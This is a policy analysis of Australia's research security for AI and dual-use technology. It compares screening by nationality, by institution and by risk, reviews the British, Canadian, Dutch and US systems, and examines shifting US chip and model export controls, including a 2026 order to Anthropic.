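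Some of the remaining work is hard to defend. A US Air Force report ranked the University of Sydney fourth for interactions with Chinese defence laboratories since 2015, including work on protecting communications from jamming, according to The Nightly's *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing*. But the same report mentions the Australian National University's part in a conference on unmanned systems and RMIT University's research on marine corrosion, which affects ferries as well as warships. A count of "interactions" doesn't distinguish between these activities.

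AI makes the compromise harder. Laurenceson's point about export controls is less reassuring for AI, because the control list barely covers it and a project can be risky without being listed. But treating all AI research as sensitive would also cover software that spots diseased wheat. Officials have to distinguish between AI projects, which takes more expertise than checking a list.

### Nationality, institution or risk?

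In August 2024 the Canberra campus of the University of New South Wales reportedly told staff it would not support joint projects with academics "affiliated with Chinese universities". The main campus in Sydney was not affected. The Canberra campus educates officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to ABC's *Chinese academic visits banned at Canberra's Australian Defence Force Academy*, a large proportion of its international students had until recently come from China. The university neither confirmed nor denied the report.

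The rule, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Excluding nationalities from research collaboration ‘ineffective’* (2024), depends on a person's employer, so it would allow a Chinese citizen at Oxford and exclude an Australian at a university in Shanghai. The article's term "nationality ban" is therefore not quite right, although in practice most of the people the rule excludes are Chinese. The table shows how the three ways of screening can treat the same person differently.

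| Proposed collaborator | By nationality | By institution | By risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen at Oxford, working on medical scans | Refused | Accepted | Probably accepted |
| Australian citizen at a Chinese defence university, working on missile guidance | Accepted | Refused | Refused |
| Chinese citizen at the same university, working on medieval poetry | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
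| French citizen in Paris with a secret contract from a foreign arms maker | Accepted | Accepted | Refused only if someone finds the contract |

A strict rule is defensible on a military campus, where a visitor may see more than the project. But Walker-Munro pointed out that Chinese intelligence could get around it by approaching the Sydney campus or another university with defence ties, or by using Chinese academics who already work in Australia or the United States. He added that friendly countries such as India, and possibly Japan, might take advanced technology given the opportunity, which is consistent with ASIO's warnings about spying by friendly countries.

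No public study seems to compare how much theft each method prevents, so the evidence is indirect. Nationality has some relevance because a government can put pressure on its citizens, especially if their families still live there. But screening by nationality treats millions of people as suspects and misses anyone of another nationality whom a foreign state recruits. Courts can also reject it, as Dutch judges did when they ruled that excluding Iranian researchers from projects that might involve missile technology was discriminatory (Pascoe 2026, *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*).

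An institution's defence links are more informative and easy to check. In the Australian cases that Home Affairs released, universities mostly acted on information about an institution, a supervisor or a funder. It probably makes sense to use the institution to decide who needs a closer look, and then judge the person and the project. This is slower, and universities need staff who can do it.

### The China Initiative

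The United States ran into problems when its investigators concentrated on one country. In 2018 its Justice Department began the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. The programme came to include cases against academics accused of hiding Chinese posts or grants on funding forms, often with no allegation that they had passed on secrets. The department ended it in 2022 after failed prosecutions and accusations of racial profiling.

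MIT Technology Review built a database of the cases and found in December 2021 that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. That rate is partly due to defendants who were overseas and never stood trial, but some cases were mistakes. Prosecutors had accused Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of concealing Chinese ties from the Energy Department. They dropped the case in January 2022 after learning that the department had not required him to disclose those ties.

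The programme also frightened scientists who had not been accused of anything. In 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues published a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The true shares may be lower, because an association of Asian American scholars ran the survey and worried people had more reason to answer it, but even half these shares would be a serious loss for American science.

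Wagner and Simon say that scientific collaboration between the United States and China has fallen sharply since 2017, even in fields far from any military use. The decline began before the China Initiative and continued through the pandemic, so the prosecutions can explain only part of it. Wagner and Simon also blame uncertainty, because researchers have to guess which collaborations are safe and may face serious consequences if they guess wrong. Walker-Munro similarly complained that after the 13 Australian grant vetoes, researchers whose projects survived learned nothing about what the ARC was looking for.

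A case like Chen's is less likely to end up in court in Australia, where penalties for an inaccurate grant declaration are generally milder, but the researcher might never get a chance to point out the mistake.

### Four other systems

| System | Who decides | What they check | Speed | Scale | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British advice team | University, with government advice | Partners and projects | Depends on the case | Over 500 cases in four years | Running |
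| British certificate | Foreign Office | Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects | 98% within 30 working days | About 35,000 applications a year | Running |
| Canadian lists | Federal research funders | Grant applicants' links to listed institutions | Part of the grant process | 11 research areas and just over 100 institutions at the start | Appears to be running |
| Dutch screening | Justis, a government screening authority | Master's students and researchers in sensitive fields | Never began | 8,000 to 20,000 a year, on different estimates | Dropped; narrower plan under study |
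| US disclosure rules | Federal funding agencies | Applicants' foreign posts, support and talent programs | Part of the grant process | Senior researchers on federal grants | Running |

#### Britain

Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team gives universities confidential advice on particular projects, and the university usually makes the decision. The team has 19 staff, 13 of them advisers in five cities (Research Collaboration Advice Team, 2026). Since March 2022 it has dealt with more than 155 institutions and over 500 cases, and AI is among the topics it advises on most. Universities report more confidence than in 2023, but these are self-ratings from a survey the team ran.

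A similar team would help in Australia, where universities complain that security agencies rarely give them tailored advice. It would be cheap because Australia has only 42 universities, but it would need legal authority to discuss named people. The Dutch advice desk, which gets more than 100 inquiries a year, has had to tell universities not to send names, CVs or publication lists, according to Ad Valvas' *Knowledge Security Desk set to use personal data* (2026). The Dutch government has drafted a bill to change this.

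Britain checks people separately, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). For example, an Indian student with a place on a robotics doctorate in Scotland sends the Foreign Office details of her past studies, publications, funding, referees and proposed research before applying for a student visa. If the office approves, she gets a certificate for that project, and she needs a new one if the project or her main supervisor changes. FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* sets out the rules.

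The British Foreign Office received 33,945 applications for Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) clearance between January and mid-November 2025, and 670 of them, about 2%, took longer than 30 working days (Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025)). The median wait in the survey of Chinese applicants to Australia was much longer, at six months, but that survey probably overstated the typical wait, and ATAS is only one step before a British visa.

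Hansard (2026) records the MP Wendy Chamberlain describing delays of up to six months in some British cases, and companies that had withdrawn from university projects because of the wait. At the University of St Andrews, a tenth of the students who needed an ATAS certificate had their start dates affected. When her office rang the Foreign Office about one case, the helpline staff did not know what ATAS was.

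Australia could usefully copy the published time limit and statistics. The nationality rule is harder to recommend. Citizens of 38 countries, including Australia, don't need an ATAS certificate, although a minister called the scheme "country-agnostic" in UK Parliament's *China* (2023). Someone with both Iranian and Australian passports may therefore be exempt when an Iranian with the same career is not.

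#### Canada

Since May 2024, Canada's federal research funders have refused grants to projects that aim to advance a listed technology if anyone on the project currently holds a post at, or receives support from, a listed institution with military or state security links. Most of the listed institutions are Chinese, and the others are Iranian or Russian.

Using both conditions avoids the main weakness of rating a whole university. A poetry scholar at a listed university can still get a grant, because poetry is not a listed technology. AI is listed, but the rule covers only projects that advance it, so a biologist who sorts cell images with ordinary AI software is unaffected.

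A list like Canada's would give the researcher in Adelaide with an honorary post in China more certainty. She could look up the university before applying and resign from the honorary post if it was listed. In Australia, she has to declare the post and wait to see whether the ARC objects.

But a foreign military can also read a public list and avoid using the institutions on it, and officials have to keep the list current. The list would catch some harmless AI projects and leave little room to argue that a particular one is safe. Like a ministerial veto in Australia, it affects only public grants. Australia would do better to respond to a match on both lists with a closer check than with an automatic refusal.

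#### The Netherlands

The Dutch government planned to have Justis check everyone who wanted to work with sensitive technology at a university, about 8,000 people a year, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Screening for researchers wising to handle sensitive knowledge* (2025). The minister had first wanted to screen only people from outside the EU, but widened the plan to avoid discrimination. DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that the universities then expected about 20,000 checks a year, mostly between May and September.

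The Dutch academy of sciences, KNAW, called mass screening too imprecise and almost impossible to carry out. NWO-I's *Research institutes NWO* (2025) added that a check before hiring does not stop someone from passing on knowledge later. For example, a check on the first day might have found nothing on the Australian academic who allegedly held undisclosed posts abroad.

In June 2026 Dutch education minister Rianne Letschert dropped the plan. Her later letter to parliament, on 1848.nl's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), says it failed on effectiveness, feasibility and proportionality. Screening 8,000 applications is possible, since Britain handles far more, but Britain has run its scheme since 2007 and reduces the work by exempting 38 nationalities. The Dutch tried to treat all applicants equally and could not process them all.

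Letschert is studying a narrower version that would cover fewer technologies and perhaps exclude students, and hopes to report to parliament in spring 2027. Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) says she is also considering making institutions control access themselves, and wants similar rules for companies so that universities don't face stricter ones. Meanwhile, Dutch universities do their own checks and stop hundreds of placements a year as too risky, though nobody knows how many of those people would have taken anything.

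She also gave universities an extra €80 million over five years for security. This may be the easiest Dutch idea for Australia to copy, since Australian universities pay for much of their own checking. The money would need conditions, or universities would spend some of it on ordinary IT.

#### The United States

American researchers who apply for federal money have to disclose foreign posts and funding, much as ARC applicants do. The American rules also make the forms more uniform across agencies. Uniform forms would help Australian researchers who apply to several funders, but only if the forms explain clearly what applicants must disclose. Chen's case shows the harm that unclear disclosure rules can do.

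The Pentagon cannot fund collaborations with institutions on the American blacklist that includes Shandong University. It has also announced an audit of American research with those institutions, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

Wagner and Simon want scientists to help sort research into three groups. Work would be "green" if the kind of harm, its likelihood and its consequences were all of low concern, "yellow" if at least one was elevated, and "red" if two were high or the consequences could be catastrophic. Green research would be open to everyone. Yellow research would mostly be open to allies, including Australia, but would allow some work with China in areas where China leads.

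Australian officials publish lists of technologies to worry about, but they have no equivalent of the green group, a list of work that researchers can safely do with a Chinese partner. The scheme is weaker on AI, because Wagner and Simon take most of their red group from existing American technology lists, which name AI as a whole. Unless someone divides the field more finely, an Australian using AI to study crop diseases with a Beijing laboratory could end up in the same group as one designing drone swarms.

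## Do Australia's own measures matter if US policy changes?

Australia gets its most capable AI models and most of its AI chips from American companies, and US export law still applies to many of these products after they arrive. The US rules have changed direction six times since January 2025, so an Australian policy that suits one year's rules may not suit the next. This includes a policy of going without Australian safeguards, whether because strict US rules make them seem unnecessary or because relaxed rules make them seem pointless.

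### How far US policy has moved

| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controls on some model weights | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
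| July 2025 | Agreed to let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case | Looser |
| June 2026 | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models | Tighter |
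| July 2026 | Lifted the Anthropic order, and eased export rules for the United Arab Emirates | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls on commercial technology, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was the first US rule to put AI model weights on a control list, though it covered only the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration dropped the rule after protests from companies and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but took 18 months to repeal it formally. In the meantime, exporters had to work out which parts still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau of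 Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that chips for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, still needed a licence, because that requirement predated the abandoned rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension of the affiliates rule to end on 9 November 2026 unless it granted an extension.

The January 2026 change concerned sales to China itself. Officials previously presumed they would refuse applications to sell H200 chips there, but they now consider each case if the exporter meets several conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test samples, and the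 buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The US still bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule only lets companies apply, so it doesn't show how many chips China has bought.

The new policy covers exports from the United States but not re-exports from other countries. If a Sydney data centre wanted to sell its used H200s to a company in Shanghai, American officials would still refuse permission by default, even if they had just let Nvidia ship new ones to the same company.

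US enforcement also depends on relations with China, so an ally that relies on it is exposed to changes in those relations. According to ABC News, Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday in Washington, early Saturday morning in Sydney. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

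Anthropic said the letter gave no specific security reason. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

*The US government can shut off access to AI at will* (Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, 2026) reports that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access within hours, without warning or a backup plan. On 26 June the US government exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos, and by 1 July it had lifted the controls on both models. Australians got Fable back the next day. But Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Australian agencies had not regained Mythos, which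 was then available only to certain American organisations.

The legal basis of the order was weak, or at least new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The June letter treated it as one and applied to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order lasted less than three weeks, and courts seldom rule that fast, so even a successful suit would probably not have ended it sooner.

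In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier model developers but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Australia can't design its security rules to meet the framework's conditions without seeing them.

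### Questions for Australian universities

The US government also influences Australian universities through research funding. In March 2025 it sent a 36-question survey to Australian researchers on US-funded projects. Some questions concerned security, such as whether their organisation had received funding from China, while others concerned diversity programmes and "gender ideology". A university with excellent security could therefore still give an answer that put its funding at risk.

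Walker-Munro (October 2025) wrote in *Foreign spies are trying to steal Australian research* that Australia had tied itself closely to American science funding and was turning to the European Union as a more reliable partner after Trump's cuts to universities.

### What US law controls inside Australia

US export law covers American-made goods, software and technology wherever they are. It also covers some foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or are made with American technology. It therefore covers Nvidia's AI chips, even though a Taiwanese company makes most of them. An Australian owner may need a US licence to send them to another country or transfer them to someone else in Australia.

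Since 19 November 2026, the owner of advanced chips may also need a US licence to rent them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres "wherever located" that provide significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It would cover a deal like INF Tech's in Jakarta. Australian law has no general equivalent, so for now Australia relies on the US rule to restrict such rentals in Melbourne too.

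The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is the number of trillions of operations it does per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 chip does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its rating is about 16,000.

| H100 chips that a Chinese company rents | Total rating | Licence needed under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
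| 500 | 8 million | No |
| 750 | 12 million | No, but at the limit |
| 1,000 | 16 million | Yes |

Spreading the chips over several sites doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the rule combines data centres that operate as one network. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies to owners who change how they use chips they already have, even if they had no part in the original export. A data centre that was already providing this much computing power has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

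US law generally doesn't cover know-how that Australians develop themselves. If the Adelaide group writes its drone navigation code without controlled American technology, US export law doesn't stop a supervisor from giving the code to a visiting student, even if it runs on an American chip. That changes if an American partner supplied part of the code under a licence. US citizens in Australia also remain subject to some American limits on helping foreign militaries.

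The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone somewhat further. It covered the private weights of models that companies trained abroad on American chips, but only models trained with far more computing power than any Australian organisation is known to have used. The November 2026 rule removed that control, so the US no longer has a general listing for model weights. It could still impose a control on one company by letter, as it did in June.

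### The case for independent safeguards

The argument for Australia's own safeguards has four steps, and different people have made different parts of it.

1. **US rules don't cover everything Australia holds.** This follows from the scope of the law. Walker-Munro's *Research Security* (2026) adds that universities will do almost all the fundamental research on AUKUS technologies, so a good deal of what needs protecting will be in Australian laboratories.
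2. **US rules can change quickly.** The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* describes Fable as a leading capability "removed from the market by sovereign decision". Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) found that foreign reaction focused more on the precedent than on the model itself.
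3. **Nobody can reverse a leak.** Walker-Munro argues that the military advantage from AUKUS technology disappears if another country uses Australian universities to steal it first.
4. **Partners share more with countries they trust.** Walker-Munro makes this argument about AUKUS, and made it about the European Union in his 2025 article.

The second and third steps matter most together. Restoring a rule that a government dropped by mistake doesn't recover what left the country in the meantime. Copying a model or a set of design notes takes hours, and the gaps between American rules have lasted months. Walker-Munro overstates the damage, however, because copying a submarine's plans doesn't stop the submarine from working.

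Warnings about sudden US policy changes are mostly about losing access to American models, which is a different problem from theft. Australia could have had perfect research security and still lost access to Fable in June. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* makes a similar distinction about AUSTEO, the marking for secrets that only Australians may see. The marking can protect a secret, but it doesn't determine who controls an AI capability built from it.

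#### Does better security bring more cooperation?

Some evidence suggests that a country's own measures matter. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a more trusted group of countries in July, it cited the country's commitment to effective export controls. But it also cited close military and commercial ties, so export controls may not have been the main reason. It also kept licence requirements for advanced AI chips, with some exceptions.

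The US made licence-free AUKUS trade depend on comparable export laws, and Australia changed its law to qualify. But the US allowed this trade while Australia's guidelines for universities were still voluntary, which suggests it cared much more about export law than about how universities check their partners.

Walker-Munro thinks Australia's main weakness is putting its rules into practice. He cites a 2024 finding that Australia had prosecuted nobody under its defence trade law since 2012, and a 2023 study he co-wrote that counted nearly 3,800 agreements between Australian universities and organisations in China. About half of those organisations were alleged to pose serious security risks. Neither figure measures how much technology leaked, but an American or British official might reasonably ask about both when deciding whether to share a design.

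The US Bureau of Industry and Security also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with new licence requirements for chips, import restrictions or a lower status in the US export system. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Australia is not on that list, and an effort to find diverted chips would help keep it off.

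#### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the EU's research fund, worth about €100 billion. Australia abandoned an attempt to join in 2023, citing the potential cost, and had reopened talks by October 2025. Walker-Munro argues that to join, Australia will have to prove it takes research security as seriously as EU countries do. In April 2024 Australia and the EU agreed to strengthen research security, including through measures to protect critical technology and counter foreign interference.

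He may be right about the politics, but the law is less demanding. Under the 2021 regulation that governs the fund, countries like Australia need scientific capacity, fair treatment of intellectual property and democratic institutions, among other things, but not a research security law. A separate provision lets the EU limit who can take part in projects that affect its strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security. Weak safeguards would therefore be more likely to keep Australia out of sensitive projects than out of the whole fund.

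In May 2024, EU governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security, although Walker-Munro says the EU "directed" its members to adopt research security policies. Some members have gone further than others. He mentions German committees that examine risky projects much as ethics committees examine medical trials. The Netherlands, however, has just dropped a screening plan. Australia would thus be joining a group whose standards vary.

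### If China can buy the chips anyway

The January 2026 rule gives critics of Australian chip controls a good argument. If American customers receive a million H200s, the rule would let officials approve up to 500,000 for China. If Australia then stopped a smuggler from sending 1,000 more, it would reduce China's supply by 0.2%. China also makes its own AI chips, which Australia can do nothing about.

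Australia's own controls can still matter while the US keeps its remaining limits. The most advanced chips are still banned, so each one smuggled to China is more useful to it than another H200. A smuggled chip can also go straight to a weapons laboratory, while a licensed sale goes to a known buyer that has to screen its users. If the US dropped these limits too, an Australian ban would have almost no effect on China's computing power.

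This objection doesn't apply to know-how. A Chinese company that can buy any chip it wants still doesn't have the Adelaide group's unpublished code. Cheaper computing power might even make stolen code or training data more useful, because the company would have the hardware to use it.

A second objection is that Australians publish most of their AI research, so a foreign military can read it without recruiting anyone. This is a strong argument for keeping safeguards narrow, but not for leaving unpublished research unprotected.

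Safeguards could also do more harm than leaks. Walker-Munro, who generally wants stronger measures, borrows a comparison to cattle shut in a stockyard, which are safe from theft but become weak and sick. Australia also risks copying strict American rules just before the US relaxes them.

### Did Australia follow the Pentagon?

The objection hardest to answer is that Australia may simply do what the US does. If so, its safeguards are not a second line of defence, and they will probably weaken when American ones do. The best evidence for this is the end of ANU's partnership with Shandong University. In late July 2026 the Pentagon added Shandong to its Section 1286 list, a blacklist of foreign institutions "engaging in problematic activities". Wong cancelled the ANU agreement about two weeks later, on 10 August.

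Walker-Munro told Pearlman that the listing appeared to have prompted the decision. 华侨网's *澳方跟风美国“黑名单”叫停中澳高校合作项目，被批丧失自主决策* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language site in Canada, says in its headline that Australia followed the American blacklist and lost its independence. It also quotes a post by One News Australia, which instead complained that Wong had held the power since May 2022 but used it only after the Pentagon acted.

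According to the same article, the government says Wong acted under Australian law and on an independent national security assessment. Her spokesperson repeated her stated reasons and added that the government still firmly supported international education and research that fitted Australia's foreign policy. The government has not publicly accepted that the American list played a part.

Both accounts could be partly true. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had listed Shandong in its public tracker since 2019, so its defence links were known well before 2026, which makes the US listing a plausible trigger. But two weeks is a short time to prepare an intelligence assessment and cancel a nine-year-old agreement, so officials may already have been working on the cancellation. Australian and American agencies also share intelligence, and both governments may have acted on the same new information.

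Wong's other decisions fit the theory less well. No American listing is known to have prompted her April decisions against the University of Sydney's tuberculosis projects with Russia and Belarus, and Walker-Munro didn't cite one to explain the cancelled stinging tree research in Queensland. The Pentagon list probably affected when Australia acted on Shandong, and possibly whether it acted at all, but it doesn't explain Australian policy in general.

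Using an American list can make sense, because the Pentagon has more people who can read Chinese defence documents than any Australian university. But if the US removed Shandong from the list as part of a trade deal, Australia would need its own reason to keep the partnership closed. Wong hasn't published her reasons, so nobody outside government knows whether she has one.

### Testing the argument on four assets

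The case for independent safeguards is much stronger for some assets than for others.

| Asset | If US rules loosen | If US rules tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Open papers | Fails | Mostly fails |
| Unpublished dual-use work | Holds | Holds |
| Imported chips | Mostly fails | Holds in part |
| Foreign models hosted in Australia | Holds against theft | Holds against theft, but not against withdrawal |

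Once a paper is openly available online, no Australian rule can undo its release, whatever US policy is. If the US tightens its rules, checking co-authors may help a researcher keep American funding, which is a reason to know the funder's conditions. Tighter US rules don't make the published paper any more dangerous.

Australian rules matter most for unpublished dual-use work because American rules mostly don't apply to it. If the US loosened every chip control, the Adelaide supervisor would still need an Australian permit to show listed code to certain visitors. If the US tightened its rules, the group would still need Australian safeguards for its own code, and American partners would probably ask for more proof of security before adding theirs. The control list is still the weak point because it covers little general AI software.

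While US export rules are tight, American law is the main restriction on the chips Australia imports, and Australia can help enforce it. In the Megaspeed case, US Commerce agents carried out checks in Singapore with the local police, and they would presumably want similar help in Australia. Australia could also require data centres to identify their customers, which would catch a foreign military that rented too few chips to reach the American threshold. If the US sold its best chips freely to China, this requirement could still keep that military out of an Australian data centre, but the benefit would be small because the military could rent the same computing power elsewhere.

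An intruder who steals a foreign model's weights from a Sydney server can keep them however US policy changes. Looser American rules increase the need for Australian ones, because the US has already removed its general control on weights and Australia's critical infrastructure law doesn't cover every data centre that might store them. The model's owner has a strong reason to protect the weights but may not run the data centre.

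Australia's security measures can't stop the US from withdrawing a model if it tightens its rules. At most, good security might help Australian agencies qualify as trusted partners next time, but there is no public evidence that poor security was why they didn't get Mythos back in July.

Models stored in Australia could soon become more valuable. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reports that the government's cyber chief has been pressing Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models there. If they agree, Australian data centres would hold unreleased weights as well as finished models, and those weights would be worth stealing as early as the first weeks of training.
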